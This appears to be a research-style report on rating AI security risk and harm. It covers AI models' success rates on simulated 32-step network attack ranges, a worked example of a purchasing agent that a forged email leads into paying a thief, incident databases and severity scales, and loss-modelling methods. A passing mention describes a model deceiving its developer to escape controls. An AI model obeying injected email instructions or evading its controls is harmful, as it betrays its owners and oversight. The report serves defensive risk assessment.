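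The result about the attacker is more convincing. When other models replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker, longer chains were still more severe in every case, but severity rose much faster with length for more capable attackers.

Hossain and colleagues' ratings of agent skills also cover combinations, such as one skill that reads private data and another that can send it out. This part of the rating is a useful warning, but it can't identify an actual combination, because a language model assigns it from one skill's files without knowing what else the owner has installed.

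### Attacks on whole networks

Cyber ranges test how well a model carries out a long chain of attack steps. The UK's AI Security Institute describes its ranges as simulated networks in which its experts arranged flaws into attack chains. A model starts with a foothold in the network and tries to reach a final goal without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours.

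Its results for 2026 show how quickly success on whole chains can change:

| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
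| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, a bit over a third more than Opus 4.6, which averaged 16. But Mythos Preview finished the whole attack three times, while Opus 4.6 never did. The institute also saw "continued improvement" on tasks that test one skill at a time but "significant improvement" on the multi-step simulations, as we would expect if small gains at each step compound over a chain.

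The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack chain in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the older version. If the steps were independent and equally hard, raising the success rate at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to produce that improvement. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. Both versions have the same name, so anyone who rated a chain's difficulty by the name of the model attempting it would have missed the change.

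Zero Energy is harder because, according to AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no planted route, so the two models found paths its designers had not put there. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

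The test conditions helped the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards against hacking were switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team may matter most. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping an attack at each of 32 steps, even a model that never made a mistake would finish only 19% of the time. But Thesis9 puts the computing cost of the quickest run at about $50. At that price, an attacker who succeeded one time in ten would pay around $500 per success, if nobody detected the earlier attempts.

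Real attacks had not matched these results by late 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were finding and fixing far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Attackers may lack access to the best models, or defenders may stop more attacks than a simulation suggests. The evidence is stronger that models don't need spectacular flaws. In most of the cases in summer 2026 where models under test reached real systems, they used basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

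### Most flaws lead nowhere

Defenders have good reason not to treat every low-severity finding as a possible step in a serious attack. Most flaws never become part of one, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Martin quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Those could form about half a million pairs. If a team raised every Low finding to High in case it formed part of a chain, it could no longer use its ratings to decide what to fix first, and flaws that are dangerous by themselves would take longer to get fixed.

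But a team need only rate the chains that reach a serious harm. The purchasing agent's owner could start with a short list of these harms, such as paying a thief, leaking suppliers' bids or losing the supplier records. For each harm, the owner would ask what an attacker must be able to do just beforehand, then what would make that possible, and so on back to something an outsider can already do. For the stolen payment, two questions are enough to reach the missing confirmation and the email the agent obeyed. Asking who would notice the theft leads to the unread mailbox. Each of the other five Low findings can stay Low unless it is on a route to a listed harm. The amount of work depends mainly on the number of harms and the routes to each, and much less on the length of the audit.

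This method misses any harm that nobody lists and any route that nobody thinks of. The second gap is serious, because two models got through a network where the designers had planted no route. An owner can narrow it by asking a capable model to look for routes to each listed harm in a copy of the system. The owner would also need to repeat the search when better models appear, because next year's attackers may complete a chain that this year's fail at the sixth step.

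## What AI incident databases count, and how they rate harm

An owner can compare a list of the harms an agent could cause with the harms AI systems have already caused. The AI Incident Database (AIID), maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, is a public record of AI incidents, which are reported events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Incidents are in one way better evidence than audit findings, because they actually happened. But anyone who summarises them still has to decide what counts as an incident, rate each one on a scale with a few levels and add up the results.

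### How an event becomes a record

Suppose a forged email makes the purchasing agent pay a thief. The theft reaches the database only if the company notices it, somebody makes it public, and somebody submits a report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that AIID takes submissions from anyone and encourages them with a leaderboard of contributors. The Collaborative reviews each submission, and an incident can have several reports.

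Whether an event qualifies depends on whose definition the reviewer uses. Sidhu and colleagues compare several, including these:

| Definition | Does a near miss count? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Yes | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system |
| OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | No | Injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
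| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Sometimes | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but also some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls |

If an employee stops the purchasing agent just before it sends $50 million to a thief, AIID's definition covers the event but the OECD's does not. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition.

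The definitions also don't specify how to count repeated harm. If the agent pays the thief $50,000 a week for eight weeks, a database could record one incident or eight. The same problem arose with Anthropic's 2026 test incidents, which numbered four by one count and seven by another. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated harm as an unsolved problem, along with how to count harm from one model that many companies have deployed. They think disagreements over definitions do more damage than disagreements over categories, because a legal definition determines what a company must report, while a database can use several sets of categories at once.

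### From a kind of harm to a level

AIID hosts several such sets, including one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The CSET set separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, and sorts harms into categories such as physical health, financial loss and human rights. The stolen payment would be a tangible financial loss that has occurred. If the owner found the thief's bank details in the supplier records before the next payment, a record could list the loss as one that may yet occur.

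The CSET taxonomy describes what kind of harm an incident involved, but CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left severity to later versions of the framework. The MIT AI Incident Tracker fills this gap by having a language model rate AIID's incidents. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how the tool originally worked:

1. The model reads all the reports on an incident, summarises them and lists the harms.
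2. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of each harm. It sees only the structured list this time, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings.
3. The model writes a short justification for each decision, so that a person can trace mistakes.

The scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each category of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13 categories, the original ten plus psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. Every incident gets a rating in every category, so "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. For example, a 2018 incident that harmed airplane passengers and crew is rated 4 for direct physical harm and 1 for malicious content.

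Rating each category separately avoids offsetting a death against a privacy breach. It also means a 4 in one category may be much worse than a 4 in another, and Mylius does not claim they are equivalent. In early spot-checks, the model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents. These differences were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those with measurable limits.

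### Two experts and ten incidents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared language models with people more carefully. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents, following the same instructions as the models and using no outside information. Each rated the severity of every incident in ten categories of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings.

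The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means the two reviewers agree perfectly, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Chance agreement is what would result if each reviewer used each level as often as they actually did but assigned the ratings at random. Kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the number of levels between the two ratings, so a gap of one level counts 1 and a gap of three counts 9.

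The reviewers' kappa for severity was 0.31, which is "fair" agreement by a common rule of thumb. This means their weighted disagreement was 69% of what random assignment would have produced. They agreed more when they sorted the incidents into the risk levels of the EU AI Act, with a kappa of 0.56.

Two reviewers can agree on most ratings and still have a kappa of 0.31. When nearly all ratings are at one level, chance agreement is already high, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Suppose both reviewers rate 90 of 100 harms as 1 and two as 2. On the other eight, one reviewer chooses 1 and the other chooses 2, with each giving the higher rating four times. They match on 92% of the ratings, but kappa is only 0.29. They agree on only two of the ten harms that at least one of them considered more than negligible. The pilot's reviewers may likewise have agreed mainly on negligible harms,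 since most ratings in the tracker are at the bottom level.

### What it takes to match the experts

After rating separately, the two reviewers discussed their differences and agreed on consensus ratings. The researchers then compared eight language models' ratings with the consensus. Several models matched or exceeded the human baseline of 0.31 for severity without any changes to their instructions.

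A model can match the baseline of 0.31 and still be a worse rater than either reviewer. The baseline measures how closely the two reviewers agreed before they talked, while a model's score measures how closely it agrees with the ratings they settled on afterwards. Each reviewer would probably have scored well above 0.31 against those final ratings, because they came partly from that reviewer's own.

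The models' consistency is another reason for doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that beat the severity baseline by the widest margins, but it was the least consistent of the eight when the researchers ran it three times on the same incidents. Its consistency averaged 69% across all the classification tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94%. The baseline is low if a model can beat it comfortably while changing its answers that often.

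Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU AI Act levels. The researchers had Opus 4.6 study the errors and suggest clearer instructions. With those instructions, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on every task. But the researchers tested the instructions on the same ten incidents used to write them, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges this, calls the study a pilot, and plans a larger one with incidents held back for testing.

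Using a model to rate incidents is still reasonable, because few organisations could pay two experts to read 1,600 incidents and a model applies the same instructions to all of them. The main difficulty is that nobody knows the correct ratings well enough to measure the model's errors. The researchers also warn that language models tend to cluster their ratings in a narrow part of a scale, which would add to the range compression that a five-level scale already causes.

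### How much one level can cover

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a copy of the tracker's data from 10 June 2026, which contained 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were rated 1 and only 10 (0.7%) were given the highest rating, 5.

How much money those ten incidents represent depends on what a 5 means. A related scale gives an idea. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk might cause by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Their severity scale draws on the work of CSET and Mylius, as the tracker's does. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, has published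 it in full, including these two categories:

| Level | Financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Under $10,000 | None, or minor injuries |
| 2 Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3 Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties |
| 4 Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths |
| 5 Catastrophic | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |

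Levels 2, 3 and 4 each cover a hundredfold range of financial losses, and the top level has no upper limit. No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

Because the scale is roughly logarithmic, it handles some cases better than CVSS. A purchasing agent that lost $50,000 would be at level 2 and one that lost $50 million at level 3, whereas CVSS and AIVSS could give the two identical scores. But a rater who is one level off typically misjudges the loss by a factor of 100, and a rater who is two levels off by a factor of 10,000. Mylius's spot-checks found errors of this size in about a fifth of incidents, although not all concerned money.

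On this scale, the 1,166 incidents at level 1 would have cost less than $12 million altogether. A single loss at the bottom of level 5 would be more than 8,000 times that total. The ten incidents at level 5 would have cost at least $1 trillion, which is hard to believe unless the model counted temporary falls in share prices. Either the tracker sets its limits elsewhere or the model rated some of these incidents far too high. Either way, these ten records largely determine any estimate of the total cost, and moving ten more from level 4 to level 5 would double the number at level 5.

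The experts' answers also show how an average rating can hide a difference in the chance of catastrophic harm. For each risk, they spread 100 points over the five severity levels. Dangerous AI capabilities and competitive races between developers had the same average severity, 3.49, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and competitive races 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so the experts may not have distinguished between the two risks.

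Saeri and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the scale. They suspect that a permanent authoritarian takeover, a level 5 harm to democracy, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million that marks level 5 for physical harm. They also say that the percentages are expert belief, not measured frequencies, and that small changes to the limits could move a risk across the 10% line they use to compare risks.

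### Ranking harms by order alone

One response to such uncertainty is to stop measuring losses and use only the order of the severity levels, as *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues. Raters can often agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, but they would struggle to agree on how much worse. Numerical scores for the same incident also vary between sources. An index that needs only the order should therefore be more reliable, and it avoids claims that nobody can support about how far apart the levels are.

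To calculate the AIH index for a category of incidents, an analyst finds the share of incidents at each severity level and adds up the shares from the lowest level to the highest. The analyst then plots the running total after each level on the horizontal axis, and the level's rank divided by the number of levels on the vertical axis. AIH is the area under the resulting line. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that more of the incidents are at the severe end.

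The severity levels in the 2025 study ranked groups of people instead of events. Vei and colleagues used 816 expert annotations of incidents from another database and ranked nine groups, such as workers, investors and vulnerable people, by how severe harm to them would be. They found that political and physical harms were the most concentrated. The ranking of harms stayed stable when they changed the order of the groups or added errors to the data.

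Giudici and colleagues apply AIH to the tracker's severity ratings, which in their data run from 0 to 5. If fₖ is the share of incidents at the k-th of m levels, the area is

AIH = the sum over all levels of fₖ × (2k − 1) / 2m

With six levels, this simplifies to (average rating + 0.5) / 6. For example, an AIH of 0.3063 for direct financial harm means the average rating was 1.34. Vei and colleagues point out that AIH is a linear transformation of an older index that averages ranks.

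AIH depends on the distances between severity levels because it averages their ranks, which treats every step between levels as equal. Relabelling the levels 1, 10, 100 and so on can't change the index, because it ignores the labels. Suppose one category has 90 incidents at level 1 and ten at level 5, and another has 50 at level 1 and 50 at level 2. Their average ratings are 1.4 and 1.5, so the second category has the higher AIH. Using the dollar ranges in the Delphi scale, losses in the first category would total at least $1 trillion, and losses in the second at most about $50 million.

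AIH is safer to use for comparing categories when one category has the larger share of incidents at or above every severity level, because any numbering that keeps the levels in order would rank that category first. The index is most likely to mislead when one category has many moderate harms and another has a few extreme ones.

### The highest score for the least harm

The tracker rates each category of harm separately for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm that the model infers from the description. To measure all three together, Giudici and colleagues used the Lorenz zonoid and two related indices. The zonoid extends the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show income inequality, to several quantities at once.

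One of these, the relative distance-Gini, starts from a table with a row for each severity level from 1 to 5 and a column for each of the three ratings. Each cell holds a number of incidents. The index measures how much the rows differ:

R = 1 / (2dn²) × the sum, over all pairs of rows i and j, of √[Σₛ ((aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ) / āₛ)²]

n is the number of rows (5), d is the number of columns (3), aᵢₛ is the count in row i and column s, and āₛ is the average count in column s. If every level had the same number of incidents, R would be 0.

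If all the incidents are at one level, that level's row differs from each of the others by 5√3, or about 8.66. There are eight such differences, counting each pair in both directions, so R is 8 × 8.66 / 150, or 0.462. R is the same whichever level the incidents share, so a category with 1,498 negligible incidents would score the same as one with 1,498 catastrophic incidents.

The index therefore ranks the tracker's categories almost exactly backwards compared with AIH:

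| Harm | AIH, direct harm | Average rating | Distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1.65 | 0.3592 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 1.40 | 0.3701 |
| Privacy | 0.3112 | 1.37 | 0.3784 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 1.34 | 0.3909 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3047 | 1.33 | 0.3870 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 | 1.14 | 0.4196 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 1.14 | 0.4377 |
| Property | 0.2595 | 1.06 | 0.4500 |
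| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 1.01 | 0.4592 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 1.00 | 0.4612 |

Environmental and infrastructure harms have the lowest AIH and the highest distance-Gini because nearly every incident is rated 1 in those categories. The second index, which is based on volume, completely reverses the AIH order for direct harm. Most of the 1,498 incidents had nothing to do with the environment, so neither index is a good measure of how severe environmental harm is when it occurs.

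Giudici and colleagues warn that high concentration values "do not by themselves indicate greater absolute severity", and that they also don't show that a harm is more common, affects more people or matters more to society. They recommend reading the indices together with AIH and other information. This warning is good but hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the most concentrated categories may deserve closer examination when people set priorities. In this dataset, a high score mostly identifies the categories with the least recorded harm.

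### Harms that leave no record

Environmental harm may still deserve attention, because the experts in the Delphi study gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if organisations and governments took sensible precautions. Yet an earlier version of the tracker had only one incident rated above negligible for direct environmental damage, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*. The experts could be too pessimistic, but incident records can't show whether they are, because a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet can't appear in them.

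The tracker also misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses, because it rates one event at a time. If a thousand purchasing agents each overpaid suppliers by $200 a week, the total would exceed $10 million a year, but probably nobody would report any single payment.

Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used system for doing so. As a result, near misses are missing from incident databases. AIID's definition of an incident includes them, but a scale of actual harm can make them look trivial. If an employee stops an agent's $50 million payment to a thief, the event would be rated negligible because the direct financial loss is zero. For the agent's owner, it would be more informative than a hundred real losses of $100, because it reveals how a very large loss could happen before one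 does.

Some researchers therefore want companies to report every incident and near miss, however minor. The obvious objection is that this would create too much work for the companies and for the officials who read the reports. Officials could use severity levels to decide which reports to read first, provided the levels reflect how bad an event could have been as well as how bad it was.

Many completed harms go unreported too. Reporting to AIID is voluntary, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* acknowledges that this biases the sample. A company that loses money to a forged email has good reasons not to report it, whereas a fake video of a politician is public from the start. This may partly explain why malicious actors account for 567 of the 1,498 incidents, the largest group, and why malicious content has the highest average rating for direct harm.

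Changes in reporting also make trends hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that incidents with moderate or high ratings in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. As with GitHub's advisories, more searching could explain part of the rise, and so could wider use of AI.

### Why OWASP trusted votes more than incidents

OWASP had to decide how far to trust such records when it revised its list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. OWASP (2026) announced that it had tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition.

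According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its classifiers found 6,639 with enough information to sort. The practitioners' vote made up three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data one quarter. The project's leaders explained that the list is meant to express a consensus, which one noisy year of data could override if the data counted for more. They thought a quarter was enough to move a risk by a tier where the vote and the data differed widely.

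The weights matter most for prompt injection, which stayed in first place. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP found that prompt injection would not make the top ten on incidents alone. If, for example, prompt injection scored 9 out of 10 in the vote and 1 on incidents, while misinformation scored 5 and 9, prompt injection would lead by 7 to 6 with OWASP's weights. Equal weights would put misinformation ahead by 7 to 5.

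OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop prompt injection, so that few clean cases reach a public database. This is plausible, and the purchasing agent's owner would be unwise to ignore forged emails just because few companies have reported losing money to them. Excessive agency rose to third place. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, in a comment that OWASP published with its announcement, called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

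But the explanation for the low count of prompt injection incidents would fit almost any low count. A company whose defences work and a company that has never noticed an attack would both report nothing. Figures on blocked attacks would help to tell them apart, but few organisations publish near misses like these.

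## Ways of reporting that keep rare large losses visible

The finance director of the company using the purchasing agent still has no estimate of how much the company could lose, because the auditor's counts don't supply one and other companies' incidents are a poor guide. Several other ways of reporting provide at least part of the answer by replacing the severity rating with an action, a probability or an amount of money.

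### From a flaw to an action

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is the decision tree from CVSS's critics at Carnegie Mellon. An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and the tree maps the answers to an action.

CERT/CC, a university vulnerability coordination centre, describes two problems with CVSS scores in *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*. It calculates that a score of 8.9 is really 60% High and 40% Critical, given the half-point deviation that CVSS allows. It also thinks the threat and the environment should be central to a decision, but raters can leave both out of a CVSS score.

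Different organisations use different trees, because a supplier writing a patch has other decisions to make than a company installing one. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, describe the tree that the US agency CISA made for governments and critical infrastructure. It has four questions, answered here for the purchasing agent's tendency to obey emailed instructions:

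| Question | Possible answers | Email flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone exploited the flaw? | No, only a sample attack exists, yes | Only a sample attack exists |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | No, yes | Yes |
| How much control does an attacker gain? | Partial, total | Partial |
| How much harm would follow for the organisation's mission and the public? | Low, medium, high | High |

The four possible outcomes, from least to most urgent, are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. These answers lead to Attend, which means supervisors should get involved and the company should fix the flaw before its normal round of updates. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, the outcome would be Act. If the analyst had rated the harm as medium, the outcome would be Track, and the company could wait for the normal round.

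An instruction to involve a supervisor is more useful to a director than the word "medium". But the tree can still hide a rare large loss. A flaw can get the most urgent label, Act, only if someone has already exploited it, so a flaw that only the auditor knows about can't get that label, however much it could cost. The top answer to the last question also has no upper limit, so a loss of $5 million and one of $500 million get the same answer.

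Chains of flaws are also a problem, because analysts normally assess one flaw at a time. The unread mailbox would get "no", "no" and "partial" for the first three questions, which leads to Track even if the harm is high. An analyst could enter the whole payment chain as a single flaw, but someone would have to find the chain first. The answers are also judgements, and *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) warns that different people may interpret the questions differently.

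### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, using data on published attack code, among other things. Empirical Security, which helps build EPSS, released version 5 on 15 June 2026, according to its *EPSS V5 Is Here*. Version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

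A company that repairs every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more has to repair over half of all published flaws. Empirical Security argues that choosing flaws by EPSS instead covers at least as much risk with far fewer repairs.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested this claim in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed each flaw's CVSS score and EPSS estimate as of 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% of flaws under each system. They then checked which flaws CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days.

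| Flaws published | Later added to the catalogue | Picked by EPSS | Picked by CVSS | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

CVSS did badly in 2025 partly because of range compression. So many flaws scored 9.8 that Martinuz and Ceravolo had to fill 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the list by publication date. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught only nine of the 40, so tie-breaking alone does not explain the advantage of EPSS that year. In the smaller 2026 group, CVSS could have caught anywhere from one to five depending on the choice, so that result is weak evidence of which system is better.

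Both systems still missed about half of the flaws that attackers later used. The test covered version 4 of EPSS, and version 5 may do better. Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of exploited flaws had an EPSS estimate above 50% beforehand. The estimates could still have been accurate. If 100,000 flaws each have a 0.1% chance of exploitation, attackers will use about 100 of them, all with low estimates.

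EPSS is little use for the purchasing agent because it covers only published flaws with a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue of software flaws. Nobody will publish a CVE record saying that one company's agent can change bank details without confirmation. Even some well-known flaws are missing from the catalogue. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 flaws that had an identifier and had been made public but had no record there.

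### The yearly chance of losing more than a given amount

A loss exceedance curve shows the chance of losing more than any given amount of money in a year. Insurers use such curves to decide how much risk to keep. Verisk, which models disasters for insurers, explains its method in *Exceedance probability curve*. It simulates many years of losses, ranks them from largest to smallest, and divides each rank by the number of years. In 10,000 simulated years, the largest loss has a yearly probability of 0.01% and the second largest 0.02%.

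Krisper recommends replacing risk matrices with this approach. The analyst estimates a range for each input, runs the simulation, and compares the curve with the losses the company is willing to accept.

For the purchasing agent, suppose that the crash happens four times a year on average and costs $20,000 each time. Suppose also that a thief has a 2% chance each year of completing the payment chain. The thief redirects payments to several suppliers, worth $625,000 a week, and nobody notices for eight weeks, so the company loses $5 million. The expected losses are similar, at $80,000 a year for the crash and $100,000 for the theft. The chances of a large loss are very different:

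| Loss in a year of more than | Crash alone | Theft alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 76% | 2% | 77% |
| $100,000 | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| $200,000 | 0.3% | 2% | 2.3% |
| $1 million | Almost 0 | 2% | 2% |
| $10 million | Almost 0 | 0 | Almost 0 |

Crashes would have to happen more than 50 times in a year to cost over $1 million, so nearly all the chance of such a loss comes from the theft. The original audit counted the crash as its only High finding and did not mention the chain.

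Reading the change notices every day would limit the theft to about one week's payments, or $625,000, and nearly eliminate the chance of losing over $1 million. It would save $87,500 a year on average, slightly more than preventing every crash would, although the audit rated the unread mailbox Low.

In the last row, a loss above $10 million looks impossible only because the example assumes that the theft always costs $5 million. Any curve made this way leaves out harms that nobody put into the simulation.

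### Models built from experts' estimates

The 2% in the example is invented, and a real company would have to get its figure from somewhere. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate such figures for attackers who use AI. They built nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. Every model has the same basic form:

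Yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One model covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies, in which criminals steal and lock a victim's files and demand payment. The researchers estimated that without AI, 10 criminal groups would make 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $800,000 in damage per success. That comes to $102 million a year worldwide. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of completing each step of an attack, such as getting into the network and spreading through it.

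The researchers then estimated how AI would change these figures. They chose test tasks of increasing difficulty and asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. Under that assumption, the experts gave a lowest and highest plausible value for each part of the model. Nine experts did this for the ransomware model, discussed their differences, and revised their estimates. For all nine models, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. The researchers then drew values at random from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of total harm.

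Based on the simulated experts' estimates, the most likely yearly harm from this kind of ransomware was $103 million, assuming attackers had the best AI of 2025. The 5th percentile was $8.8 million and the 95th was $1.75 billion, about 200 times the 5th. The human experts expected AI to increase the harm much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

A 200-fold range is hardly more precise than a severity level. It spans two levels of MIT FutureTech's scale, on which level 3 starts at $1 million and level 4 at $100 million. The range does at least show the uncertainty, but only about the average yearly harm, so losses in an unusually bad year could be even higher.

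Treating rare losses carelessly can make a danger seem to shrink. In two of the nine models, AI appeared to reduce expected harm. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. Removing the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average, even if nothing has become safer.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and consider the results more useful for comparisons. They think people find extreme losses hard to estimate intuitively, and that modelling these losses separately would probably help. They suggest that decision-makers may find the probability of exceeding a given amount of harm more useful than the expected harm.

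Researchers can check expert estimates to some extent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the same approach in more detail, reports a test in which the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer in one field, and it is easier to notice a badly wrong estimate than to produce an accurate one.

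Experts have not agreed on a best method. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop with 22 specialists. They write that most current models assume the inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose half the ransomware groups make 100 attempts a year with a 2% success rate, and the other half make 300 with a 10.8% success rate. The averages are 200 attempts and 6.4%, and multiplying them gives 12.8 successes per group. The true average is 17.2, because the groups that try more often also succeed more often. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related.

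### The purchasing agent's audit, rewritten

A company doesn't need a full simulation to improve its one-page summary. The auditor could keep the original count and add a few lines:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Findings | 0 critical, 1 high, 3 medium, 6 low |
| Test effort | Two people for five days, with 200 forged emails. Nobody tested the payment service itself. |
| Worst credible outcome | A thief receives $625,000 a week in supplier payments for eight weeks, for a total of $5 million. |
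| Chain that reaches it | A forged email makes the agent change bank details without confirmation, and nobody reads the notice. The testers completed the chain in a copy of the system. |
| Yearly chance | Between 0.2% and 10%, with 2% as a middle guess. This is the auditor's judgement, as the company has no record of such thefts. |
| Assumed model and permissions | The model version in use during the audit. The agent can change any supplier's bank details and pay any invoice without approval. |
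| New rating needed if | The model, tools, permissions or payment limits change, someone reports a similar theft elsewhere, or six months pass. |

The auditor already has the facts for the entries on test effort and permissions. The $5 million figure takes a little more work to establish, but the company can check it against its payment records. Only the yearly chance is mostly guesswork, and the auditor says so in the report.

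"Credible" needs some explanation, because almost any agent with a payment tool could cause a disaster in theory. If every report described one, directors would soon ignore such warnings. The auditor can limit this problem by stating whether testers completed the whole chain, completed each step separately, or only reasoned that the chain was possible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) does something similar for harms for which nobody can defend a probability, using the available evidence to rate how plausible they are, with labels such as "weakly plausible".

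Testing alone can't establish a maximum loss. A payment limit that the agent cannot override is a much better basis for one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which discusses insurance for AI agents, suggests that a system has much less tail risk if it never makes an unauthorised payment under sustained attack, but this overstates what passing such a test can establish.

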